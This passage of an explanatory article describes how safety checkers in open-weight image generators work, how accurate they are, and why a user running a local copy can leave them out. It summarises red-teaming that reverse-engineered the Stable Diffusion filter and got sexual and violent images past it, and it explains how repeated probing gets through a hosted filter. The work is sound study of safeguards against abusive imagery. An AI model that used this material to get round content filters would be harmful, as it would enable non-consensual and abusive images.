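# Safety Checkers in Open-Weight Image Generators: What Happens When Users Run the Filter Themselves

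## What are open-weight image generators, and where does a safety checker sit?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana are hosted services, which run on the company's servers. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets a picture back. The developer of an open-weight generator instead publishes its trained parameters, or weights, as files that others can download and run, though the licence may limit how they use them. A copy that runs on hardware the user controls is called a local copy.

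Several open-weight image generators come with a safety checker, or filter. This is a separate program that inspects a prompt or a finished image and blocks or flags it. The provider runs the filter on a hosted service, where users can't access it, but someone with a local copy of the generator decides whether to run the filter at all. How useful the filter is on a local copy depends first on how it is connected to the generator, and also on people and the law.

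### From noise to a picture

Most open-weight generators in wide use are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). To train one, a developer adds random noise to captioned photographs and has a neural network estimate the noise in each. The training program adjusts the network's parameters slightly whenever an estimate is off. After a great many pictures, with noise levels ranging from a light grain to pure static, the network can separate picture from noise quite well. Because the network also receives the captions, its estimates depend on their wording.

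Making a new picture then takes four steps:

1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The software fills a grid with random values. There is no picture in it yet.
3. The main network estimates, given the prompt, which part of the grid is noise, and the software subtracts some of it. This step repeats many times.
4. A decoder turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels.

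The number of times the third step repeats varies. In the timing tests in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the base version of the model repeated it 50 times and a faster version 16 times. Black Forest Labs is a company in Freiburg, Germany, founded in 2024 by former Stability AI employees, and its FLUX models come up often in this debate. Editing an existing photograph works much the same way, except that the model receives the photograph along with the prompt.

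Image generators differ in how they produce a picture. FLUX.2, the generation before FLUX 3, uses rectified flow, in which the network learns a more direct route from noise to picture. Nvidia's first image generator, from November 2026, instead builds a picture piece by piece, the way a language model writes a sentence. A program that inspects prompts or finished images can work with any of these designs because it needs nothing from inside the generator.

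A user who runs an open-weight image generator downloads the model's weights, the code that runs them, and sometimes a safety checker. The weights for FLUX 3 Image Klein come to 11.2 gigabytes, or half that in a compressed version. The code can be the developer's own or a general-purpose program such as ComfyUI. The files for FLUX.2 [dev], the largest publicly released FLUX.2 model, include filters that check prompts and output images for sexual content and content that infringes intellectual property. A business that doesn't want to assemble these parts can pay for the hosted version of the same model. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) describes this as a choice about how much of the surrounding system a business wants to operate itself, and that system includes the filter.

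### Five places for a safeguard

A developer can act at five points to stop a model from generating certain pictures. Black Forest Labs, for example, describes measures at all five in FLUX.2 [dev]'s model card, the page of technical information that accompanies the files.

1. In the training data. The company removed several categories of sexual imagery, and known images of child sexual abuse, before training began.
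2. In the weights. After the main training it put the model through several rounds of fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, to suppress certain concepts.
3. At the prompt. A filter checks the words, and on the hosted service also any uploaded photograph, before the generator starts.
4. At the output image. A filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it.
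5. At the platform or account. The company may ban customers of its hosted service who repeatedly break the rules, and it sends takedown requests to websites that misuse its models.

Not all of these safeguards remain in place once someone downloads the model. Data filtering and fine-tuning shaped the weights of FLUX.2 [dev], so everyone who downloads it gets their effects. The prompt and output filters come with the weights as separate code. Little remains of the account measures. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, requires users to provide contact details and accept the terms before it releases the files, but there is no account to suspend if a local copy produces harmful images. Black Forest Labs acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that others can run open-weight models without its oversight and without appropriate safeguards.

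A safety checker is easy to remove because it runs after the generator has finished making the image. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) used public code to work out how the checker operates in Stable Diffusion, the first open-weight generator to reach a mass audience. The software converts the finished image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then compares that list with stored ones for unwanted concepts and blacks out the image if the match is too close. The checker therefore controls only whether the user sees an image that already exists in the computer's memory. A prompt filter runs before the generator, but the generator doesn't depend on it either and processes whatever text it receives. Whoever controls the computer can therefore run the generator without either.

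### August 2022

The first outsiders to run Stable Diffusion on their own machines did just that, because the checker had not arrived yet.

Stability AI, a London start-up, developed the model with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway. On 10 August 2022 it began the first stage of the release, for researchers only, with Hugging Face hosting the weights, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, dated 18 August 2022, reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code by the following week. It also noted that the model lacked the filters OpenAI used to keep its hosted generator, DALL-E 2, from producing images of public figures or highly toxic content.

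The public release followed on 22 August. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers had added the safety checker to the code only three days before. The French AI news site ActuIA reported that the checker was on by default and that users could disable it. A week later, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

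Rando and colleagues favour releasing models in stages because a small first audience can find a system's limits before everybody has it. Stability AI's first stage lasted twelve days, and for about nine of them there was no filter to examine. A longer trial would not necessarily have produced a good filter, but the thousand or so people best placed to find its faults had only about three days to do so. By then, it was also clear that the generator worked well without a filter.

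### What people can download in late 2026

Users have many more models to choose from since then, and some of the newest are small. Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen-Image with 20 billion parameters in August 2025. Its successor of September 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1, uses 7 billion for the part that makes the picture, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Alibaba also dropped the older model's Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. Black Forest Labs found Hunyuan Image 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, the most vulnerable of the models it compared in its own safety tests.

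Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 in July 2026 and promised open-weight versions within the year. *Black Forest Labs releases FLUX 3* (van Weelie, 2026) listed FLUX 3 Dev among the planned variants. So far the company has released a small one, FLUX 3 Image Klein, on 15 October. FLUX 3 Dev, whose name suggests it is the counterpart of FLUX.2 [dev], does not appear to be out as of early December. The newest release, described in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026), is a hosted model that came out on 3 December. Companies can license FLUX weights and run them on their own infrastructure, but this requires a contract between two businesses, which is different from releasing a file that anyone can download.

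| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | Non-commercial | Black Forest Labs |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | January 2026 | 4 to 9 billion | Apache 2.0 for the 4-billion versions, non-commercial for the 9-billion ones | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7 billion | No longer Apache 2.0 | TechNode |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | FLUX Kommunity License | Black Forest Labs |
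| Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B (Nvidia) | November 2026 | About 30 billion | Non-commercial research and evaluation | Faisal |

Most current open-weight image generators can edit photographs, which bears directly on filters. Stable Diffusion could already rework an existing picture in 2022, but FLUX 3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image-2.1 each accept up to ten reference images and can change one part of a picture while leaving the rest alone. Some models, such as Krea 2, an open model with 12.9 billion parameters, generate images but do not edit them.

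The other is hardware. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Image Klein needs a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, and reports that an RTX 4070, a gaming card, makes a picture in under nine seconds. Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Qwen-Image-2.1 takes less than half a minute per image on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. Even FLUX.2 [dev] fits on a high-end home card in compressed form, although in Black Forest Labs' example the text encoder runs on a remote server. Larger models can need more, but a smaller one is enough to make a convincing picture of a person. Nvidia's reference set-up for its new model calls for four H100s, which are data-centre chips, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*.

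The available figures on how many people use these files are download counts. Black Forest Labs claimed in February 2026 that its founding team had contributed three of the four most popular open-weight AI models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total. That presumably includes Stable Diffusion, which several of the founders helped create. FLUX.2 [dev] alone had 223,253 downloads in a single month in early 2026. These numbers are only a loose guide to the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times, and copies that users share directly with each other aren't counted. It is also impossible to tell from download counts how many copies run with a checker attached.

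### The two harms at the centre of the debate

Two abbreviations appear in nearly everything developers write about the safety of these models. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and here includes material generated by AI. When Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the FLUX.2 models before release, the nearly 4,000 test prompts targeted only these two categories.

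In August 2022, the press worried at least as much about fake pictures of public figures as about NCII and CSAM. The law is surely part of the reason for the focus on these two, since the company's risk assessment focuses on unlawful content. So is the lack of any obvious legitimate use for them. A horror film-maker has a good reason to want gore, and Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust the gore filter on its hosted service to suit their legitimate uses. It describes no such setting for NCII or CSAM.

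The harm also takes little to cause. An intimate image of a classmate can do damage even if only three people see it and all of them know it is fake, whereas a fake news photograph has to reach and fool a large audience, which gives platforms and journalists some chance to intervene. The user can start from an ordinary photograph of the kind most people have online, because models that run at home now accept photographs as input. The provider of a hosted service has a chance to notice the request, but with a local copy, any check before the image exists has to come from the model's weights or from a filter that the user has left running.

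NCII is also difficult for an output filter because identifying it can require information that isn't in the picture. Black Forest Labs told the people who labelled the test images to consider whether the person was in a state of undress and whether they were still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded photographs or general knowledge. A checker that receives only the finished picture can check for nudity, but it has no access to the prompt or the original photograph, and no picture shows whether the person consented.

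## How do safety checkers decide, and how accurate are they?

The checker released with Stable Diffusion v1.4 in August 2022 is probably the best understood of the downloadable filters, because outsiders reverse-engineered it and several research groups have since tested it. Like this checker, most later filters score the image or the prompt and block anything that scores above a threshold.

### From a picture to a score

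The Stable Diffusion checker relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP has an image half and a text half, and each turns its input into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained the two halves to produce similar embeddings for a picture and its caption. The embedding of the word "nudity" should therefore be fairly close to the embeddings of pictures that show nudity.

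The developers chose 17 words and phrases for content they wanted to block, ran them through the text half, and stored the 17 embeddings with the checker, without the words themselves. When the generator finishes a picture, the checker runs it through the image half and works out how similar the result is to each stored embedding. The measure is called cosine similarity:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

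Here v is the picture's embedding and c is a stored one. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the result. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

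Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. These thresholds are low on a scale that goes up to 1 because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a piece of text a high similarity, even when the text describes the picture well.

There are also three "special care" concepts, which stand for depictions of children. If a picture matches any of them, the checker becomes stricter about all 17 of the others. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reprints the code that does this, and it comes down to one line:

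score = cos(v, c) − t + a

The threshold for the concept is t. The adjustment a is normally 0 but rises to 0.01 once the picture has matched a special-care concept, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. (The code outline in Rando and colleagues' appendix appears to swap these two values of a, though their main text describes the rule correctly.) If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the software replaces the whole picture with black and prints a warning that suggests trying again with a different prompt.

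Here is an example with invented numbers and only three concepts.

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.172 | 0.19 | −0.018 | −0.008 |
| B | 0.204 | 0.21 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.18 | −0.030 | −0.020 |

The user would normally see this picture, since all three scores are negative. If the picture also matched a special-care concept, the score for B would rise above zero and the user would get a black square. A single score above zero is enough to block the picture, however low the others are, because the checker doesn't average them.

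### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a checker has only one concept and ten pictures to check. Five are prohibited, with similarities of 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.185 and 0.17. The other five are harmless, with similarities of 0.195, 0.175, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. These numbers are also invented.

| Threshold | Prohibited pictures let through (false negatives) | Harmless pictures blocked (false positives) |
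|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.165 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all ten pictures correctly, because one of the harmless pictures scores higher than two of the prohibited ones. Lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited images but eventually blocks more harmless ones too. The programmers knew this and explained in a comment in the code that Boykis reprints that a higher adjustment makes the filter stronger "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images."

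To block fewer safe images and also miss fewer unsafe ones, a developer needs a score that separates the two groups better. Until then, someone has to decide which error is worse. The answer will differ between a children's drawing app and a tool for medical illustrators, but a checker with one fixed set of thresholds applies the same tradeoff to both.

### What the first checker missed, and what it blocked

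Rando and colleagues worked out what the 17 stored concepts were and found that all of them concern sex or nudity. In their tests, the checker let violent and gory pictures through. The special-care rule only tightens the sexual concepts, so violent pictures of children passed too. They also found that users could get sexual images past the checker, even though sexual content is the only kind it covers.

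Some of the false positives were odd. When the researchers generated harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 out of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts, "nsfw" (not safe for work, the usual internet label for sexual material). Presumably it learned that association from its training captions, since it is unlikely that anyone added it on purpose. Certain abstract pictures also matched the sexual concepts. The checker also blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis wanted for a blog post, and Boykis could only guess which of the 17 concepts the picture had matched.

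These are anecdotes, and fifteen pictures is a small sample. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) used captions from a public collection as prompts to generate 4,614 images with Stable Diffusion, and the checker flagged 36 of them, or 0.8%. It flagged images notably more often when the prompt mentioned a woman. The researchers couldn't tell whether the generator had produced more sexual pictures for those prompts or the checker was quicker to flag pictures of women. Either is plausible. Other filters for sexual content do have the second problem. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of the three classifiers tested on artworks wrongly flagged nudes of women significantly more often than nudes of men.

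*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejected the checker as a way to measure inappropriate images because of its "high false positive rate." That finding is compatible with the 0.8% rate because the paper used thousands of prompts collected for their potential to produce inappropriate pictures, so many more of its images would have been borderline. It also used a different standard, counting exposed genitals as inappropriate but accepting pictures that were merely provocative. The checker has a stored concept for bare breasts, so pictures it flagged as designed could count as false positives by that standard. The paper still considered the checker suitable for warning users and hiding images they might not want to see.

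### Putting a number on it

Researchers usually report a filter's accuracy with three figures. Precision is the share of blocked items that really were prohibited. Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter blocked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the threshold at 0.19, the filter blocks four of the ten invented pictures. Three of those four are prohibited, so precision is 3/4. There are five prohibited pictures in total, so recall is 3/5. F1 is 0.67. It lies closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average would, so a filter can't make up for very poor precision with excellent recall. But F1 treats precision and recall as equally important and ignores how many harmless items the filter correctly lets through, and both limitations cause problems later.

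Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the most useful test of the Stable Diffusion checker in *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated, and labelled them by hand in 11 categories. Only the sexual content category fairly tested the checker's main job. The checker, a free program from 2022, did better there than its reputation suggests. Its F1 score was 0.785, second among the seven classifiers that covered sexual content, behind OpenAI's much larger GPT-4V at 0.847.

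The checker's F1 was 0.833 on images from the web but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, where it ranked fifth out of seven. The lower score is the relevant one here, because an output filter in an image generator only judges AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues found that generated images differ from web images in style, layout and noise. Two other classifiers trained only on real-world images also did worse on generated ones, while one trained only on generated images did better on them. Most of the generated images in the test came from Stable Diffusion itself, so the scores may not carry over to the output of a 2026 model.

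The labels also have limits. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the errors counted against a filter therefore involve pictures that reasonable people would disagree about. Qu and colleagues also say that the dataset contains no CSAM, which is illegal to possess, so a good score for sexual content doesn't directly measure how well a filter would catch CSAM.

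The checker does much worse when the test covers everything a person might call unsafe. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited outsiders to look for harmful output, the checker flagged only 40% of the images people had marked unsafe. The researchers note that it looks mainly for sexual content and so was likely to miss the rest. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the humans 59.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips and 89.2% for OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service.

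Other checkers also have narrow coverage. Across the classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and far lower for hate, harassment and self-harm. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) describes another image filter that does well on pornography and less well on other risks, and none of the existing filters in that comparison was designed to detect copyright problems. The name "safety checker" could easily lead a deployer to expect more than nudity detection.

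### Filters with a written policy

Newer filters use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and text together as input and outputs text. The deployer writes down what is prohibited, and the model outputs whether the picture breaks those rules, rather than comparing the picture with a fixed list of concepts. A magazine that publishes war photography could in principle permit blood and forbid pornography by editing the written rules.

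Google's ShieldGemma 2 is one of these. It has 4 billion parameters, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes ready-made policies for sexually explicit images, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The software takes the model's likelihoods for the answers "Yes" and "No" and turns them into a score:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the likelihood, and T and α are settings that make the score more or less cautious. With T at 1 and α at 0, the score is the likelihood of "Yes" divided by the sum of the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a likelihood of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, the score is 0.75. A deployer would block the picture with a threshold of 0.7 and show it with a threshold of 0.8. The score is calculated very differently than in 2022, but the final step is still to compare it with a threshold.

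LlavaGuard, from a group mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, comes in versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its default policy has nine categories, each listing what an image may and may not show, and the model returns a rating, a category and a written reason. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained it partly on examples in which they had changed the policy to make a prohibited picture acceptable, which taught the model to follow the policy it was given. They stress that the right threshold depends on the use.

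Both developers report good results on their own tests. The larger LlavaGuard had a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0%. On Google's synthetic test set, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 88.6% for sexual content. LlavaGuard's F1 on the same test was 80.0% with Google's policy and 63.0% with its own.

Both scores fell when Google used pictures from UnsafeBench, which it had relabelled to fit its own policies. ShieldGemma 2 dropped to 64.2% for sexual content, and LlavaGuard to 42.1% with Google's policy. Part of the drop may come from the mix of pictures. In Google's own test set, 39% of the sexual-content examples were violations, while the relabelling had removed many of the positives from UnsafeBench. When violations are rarer, the same false-alarm rate lowers precision, and therefore F1, by more.

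The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group published a more recent comparison in *SingGuard* (2026), which also introduced its own family of filters. The company tested a range of models on images without accompanying text. The table gives F1 scores on the broad UnsafeBench collection and on a set of pornographic and harmless images.

| Model | UnsafeBench, many categories | Pornography |
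|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, hosted) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters or fewer | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SingGuard-8B (Ant Group) | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LlavaGuard is now ahead of ShieldGemma 2 in both columns, the reverse of Google's result. Each developer's model scores well on that developer's own test, and the order of the others depends on whose policy and pictures the tester used. Ant Group also had an advantage because its training data included other images from UnsafeBench, though not the official test images. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on only three kinds of content, but the test covered many more. Current downloadable filters seem fairly good at recognising pornography, with F1 mostly between 0.85 and 0.92, but their scores for everything else seem to vary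 too much to rely on without a local test.

Ant Group's own benchmark also gives precision and recall separately, which are more informative than F1. It has 40,663 images, about a quarter of them unsafe. A filter called LLaVAShield caught 99% of the unsafe images, but its precision was only 34%, so it blocked about two-thirds of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 missed almost half of the unsafe images. SingGuard-8B caught 96% of them with a precision of 70%, while the smaller SingGuard-4B caught 86% with a precision of 89%. SingGuard-4B has the higher F1, but a deployer who is mainly worried about missing unsafe images should probably pick SingGuard-8B.

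The newer filters are also larger and slower. ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters, more than two-thirds as many as FLUX 3 Image Klein, a generator it might be checking. In Ant Group's tests, SingGuard took 0.43 seconds to answer directly and 7.28 seconds when it reasoned through the policy rule by rule. A company can handle the extra computation more easily than someone with an 8-gigabyte graphics card, and a filter that slows down every picture gives even a well-meaning user a reason to turn it off.

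### A small filter for prompts

Hugging Face's NCII-Light-Guard v0.1 checks the text of an image-editing request instead of the image. It scores the risk that the edit would undress or sexualise the person in the photo. The model has about 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* presents it as a minimal step, light enough for anyone to run, and does not promise that it will catch everything.

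The card reports an F1 of about 0.92 and an accuracy of about 99% on 971 test prompts. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the filter classified correctly. Only 70 of the prompts were risky requests that the filter should flag, and the other 901, or 93%, were harmless. A filter that let everything through would therefore be 93% accurate without catching a single risky request. The filter's whole contribution is the gain from 93% to 99%, which looks small because so few of the prompts were risky. Hugging Face itself notes that the accuracy figure comes from a very unbalanced test.

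F1 is better, but it doesn't show whether a filter's errors are missed risky prompts or wrongly blocked harmless ones. Suppose the filter missed 10 of the 70 risky prompts and blocked no harmless ones. Precision would be 1, recall would be 0.86, and F1 would be 0.92. If it instead caught all 70 but wrongly blocked 12 harmless prompts, recall would be 1 and F1 would still be 0.92. The card doesn't give recall separately, so a deployer can't tell from it whether the filter misses one risky prompt in seven or none.

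Real abusive requests are hard to collect and unpleasant to handle, so Hugging Face had a Grok model write most of the positive examples, after large open-weight models had declined to. People then relabelled about 1,400 doubtful cases by hand. The test prompts came from the same mixture as the training prompts, although the developers avoided dividing similar prompts between the two sets. The score therefore measures how well the filter recognises the kinds of requests it was trained on, many of them written by a single model. Hugging Face warns that real prompts will differ, that the filter works mainly in English, and that its results still vary noticeably with the gender of the person in the request.

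Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* describes a successor and gives the figures its predecessor lacked. The test set has 980 prompts, again with 70 positives, and the card lists the errors at several thresholds. Four thresholds are enough to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Harmless prompts blocked | Abusive prompts missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 7 | 0.851 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
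| 0.50 | 9 | 10 | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 10 | 0.923 | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 12 | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.892 |

When the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the filter blocks four fewer harmless prompts on this test and misses the same ten abusive ones. Above 0.80, blocking fewer harmless prompts means missing more abusive ones. F1 is highest at 0.95, where recall is lowest, so a deployer who chose the threshold by F1 alone would let through the largest number of abusive requests. Hugging Face recommends no threshold and leaves the decision to whoever uses the filter. The test has only 70 positives, so each one changes recall by 1.4 percentage points, and small differences between rows could easily be due to chance. According to the card, recall drops well below these figures when users disguise their wording.

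### How common the abuse is

A filter's mistakes depend on what people send it as well as on the filter. If a filter received 1,081 requests, 655 of them abusive, a recall of 0.92 would stop about 603 of the abusive requests and let about 52 through. This mix follows from the percentages in AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of image-editing tools. At a recall of 0.857, as for the newer Hugging Face filter at a threshold of 0.50, about 94 would get through. Even the higher recall, which stops most of the abuse, would soon let thousands of abusive requests through on a busy service.

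The recall of 0.92 in this example is an assumption. It happens to equal the F1 of NCII-Light-Guard v0.1, but F1 is a different measure, and that figure comes from a tidy test set rather than actual use. The recall of these filters in actual use is unknown. To measure it, people would have to label a sample of real requests, including ones the filter let through. A hosted service could draw that sample from its own logs, but local copies have no central logs.

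False positives become the main problem when abuse is rare. At a threshold of 0.50, the newer filter blocked 9 of 910 harmless test prompts, or about 1%. In the mix above, it would wrongly block about four of the 426 harmless requests and correctly block more than 560 abusive ones. In a hypothetical photo-editing app that receives 10,000 requests, only 50 of them abusive, the same filter would catch about 43 abusive requests and wrongly block about 98 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Roughly seven in ten refusals would then be mistakes.

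The filter is the same in both cases, and its precision falls from about 99% to about 30% only because the requests are different. It is therefore risky to apply a precision figure from a test in which 7% or 39% of the items are violations to a service where the share is unknown. People who use a generator for ordinary purposes might also come to think the filter is broken, because nearly every refusal they see is a mistake.

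Hugging Face advises treating the newer filter as one signal for human review, not as an automatic block. This is sensible on a service with moderators, but on a local copy the only person available to review the flag is the one who wrote the prompt.

### What neither the prompt nor the picture shows

Consent is the hardest case, because a more accurate filter would not solve it. Hugging Face says that consent can't be identified from a prompt, and that its filter's output is therefore a signal of risk. A woman editing a photograph of herself could type the same prompt as a stranger who copied that photograph from her social media page, so no amount of training on prompts will enable a filter to tell them apart.

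Bouchaud and Faddoul of AI Forensics, the non-profit behind the audit, point out in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that people also make explicit images for consensual reasons, so detecting nudity in a picture is not enough to identify NCII. They argue that a test for NCII has to establish whether the person in the uploaded photo is still recognisable in the result. That requires comparing the two pictures, which neither the Stable Diffusion checker nor Hugging Face's prompt filters can do.

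Even with the prompt, the original photo and the result, a filter could determine only that a particular person appears in a sexual image. It couldn't determine whether she agreed, perhaps in a conversation weeks earlier. She may have agreed to one picture but not another, or agreed and then changed her mind. Age is a similar problem, since a picture shows only how old someone looks, and a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can look the same. Legality can also depend on facts outside the image. Helff and colleagues give the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others.

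Developers have to use some visible feature as a stand-in for consent. The cautious rule is to block every sexual edit of a real person's photo. Hugging Face's labels come close to this rule, counting a prompt as positive if the edit would carry a risk of nudifying or sexualising someone in a real photo. That seems reasonable for a public image editor, where a refusal harms a consenting adult far less than a missed request can harm a victim. But it affects what the scores mean, because the test counts it as a success when the filter blocks a woman from making a sexual edit of her own photo.

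## What changes when the person being filtered holds the filter?

Accuracy tests use fixed prompts and pictures, so they don't measure how people react to a refusal. Someone who gets a refusal can give up, reword the request or open a second account. With a local copy, they can also run the generator without the filter. The value of a good accuracy score therefore depends on what the user wants and on who controls the computer.

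### Three jobs for one checker

A checker can have three quite different jobs, and a filter that does one of them well may be useless at another.

One job of the filter is to spare people pictures they don't want to see. Generators sometimes produce nudity that nobody asked for, and a teacher making a worksheet would be glad if a filter caught it. The filter's test scores predict the teacher's experience fairly well, because the teacher isn't trying to get anything past it. If 10 out of 1,000 pictures would contain unwanted nudity and the filter catches 90% of such pictures (a recall of 0.9), the teacher would see about one of the ten.

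Another job of the filter is to stop someone from making a prohibited picture on their own computer. This user wants the filter to fail and decides whether it runs.

A checker can also run on a hosted service, where users can't switch it off but may have an identical copy on their own computers. For example, if a small company builds an app on FLUX.2 [dev] and relies on the filters that come with the model, its users can download the same files.

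People who want a prohibited picture can defeat a filter by removing it from the generator or by probing it repeatedly to learn what it lets through.

| Job of the checker | Removal | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing a willing user unwanted pictures | Possible, but the user wants the filter | No motive |
| Restraining an unwilling user on their own machine | Possible at any time | Possible but unnecessary |
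| Guarding a hosted service | Impossible without breaking into the provider's systems | The main threat |

### Why accuracy matters little on the user's own machine

Probing the safety checker for weaknesses takes time and often fails, while people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can leave the checker out. They therefore have almost no use for a way around it, which is much more useful against a website that uses the same checker.

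A short formula shows how little accuracy helps here:

share of abusive attempts stopped = k × r

Suppose people leave the filter running for 20% of abusive attempts. A filter with a recall of 0.80 then stops 16% of all abusive attempts, and one with a recall of 0.99 stops just under 20%. Raising recall from 0.80 to 0.99 therefore gains only about four percentage points. If people left the filter running for 40% of abusive attempts, a recall of 0.80 would be enough to stop 32%.

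These values of k are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real value. It probably depends more on how easy the software makes it to remove the filter, and on how determined people are, than on how accurate the classifier is. Accuracy may have some indirect effect, because someone who removes the filter for blocking harmless pictures won't have it if they later try to make a harmful one.

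### What a provider can do that a user's computer can't

On a hosted service, the filter is only one of the provider's tools.

| Measure | Hosted service | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The provider can record prompts, uploads and refusals | Any record stays on the user's computer, where the user can delete it |
| Limits on attempts | The provider can cap the number of requests | Only the speed of the hardware limits the user |
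| Account bans | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Reports to authorities | The provider can report suspected crimes | Nobody else sees the picture unless the user shares it |
| Patches | One change reaches every user at once | Each user decides whether to install the change |

Most of the other measures depend on the logs. A provider that doesn't record refusals can't tell when an account reaches its fifth. Logs also let a provider correct mistakes later. If it improves its filter in March, it can run the new version on requests from February, find abusive ones that the old version missed, and close those accounts. When the filter runs on a local copy, nobody else has logs to check for what it missed.

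But logs also let the provider read every user's prompts and look at their uploaded photographs, even though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Someone who works with confidential pictures has a good reason to prefer to run the generator locally.

Hosted and downloadable checkers also differ in how updates reach users. A hosted service that used the Stable Diffusion checker could add an eighteenth concept to its list and apply the stricter filter to every user the same day. The developer of a downloadable checker can only publish a new file and hope that people install it, and those who want the pictures it would newly block have the least reason to do so.

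The generator itself has the same problem. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that if someone discovers a vulnerability after release, the company can't withdraw every copy of the model. Deleting the files from Hugging Face would stop new downloads from that site, but it wouldn't affect copies that people already have or share with each other.

Black Forest Labs tries to extend some supervision beyond its own servers. In the FLUX.2 [dev] model card, it reserves the right to approach known deployers at random and check that they use filters or manual review. This could work for a company with a public website, but not for a deployer that Black Forest Labs doesn't know about.

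### How small miss rates add up

Suppose a filter on a hosted service misses 1% of prohibited requests, which would be better than almost any result in published tests. One attempt then has a 99% chance of ending in a refusal. Two attempts both end in refusals with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. In general, if m is the miss rate and n is the number of attempts, and if the attempts are independent:

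chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)^n

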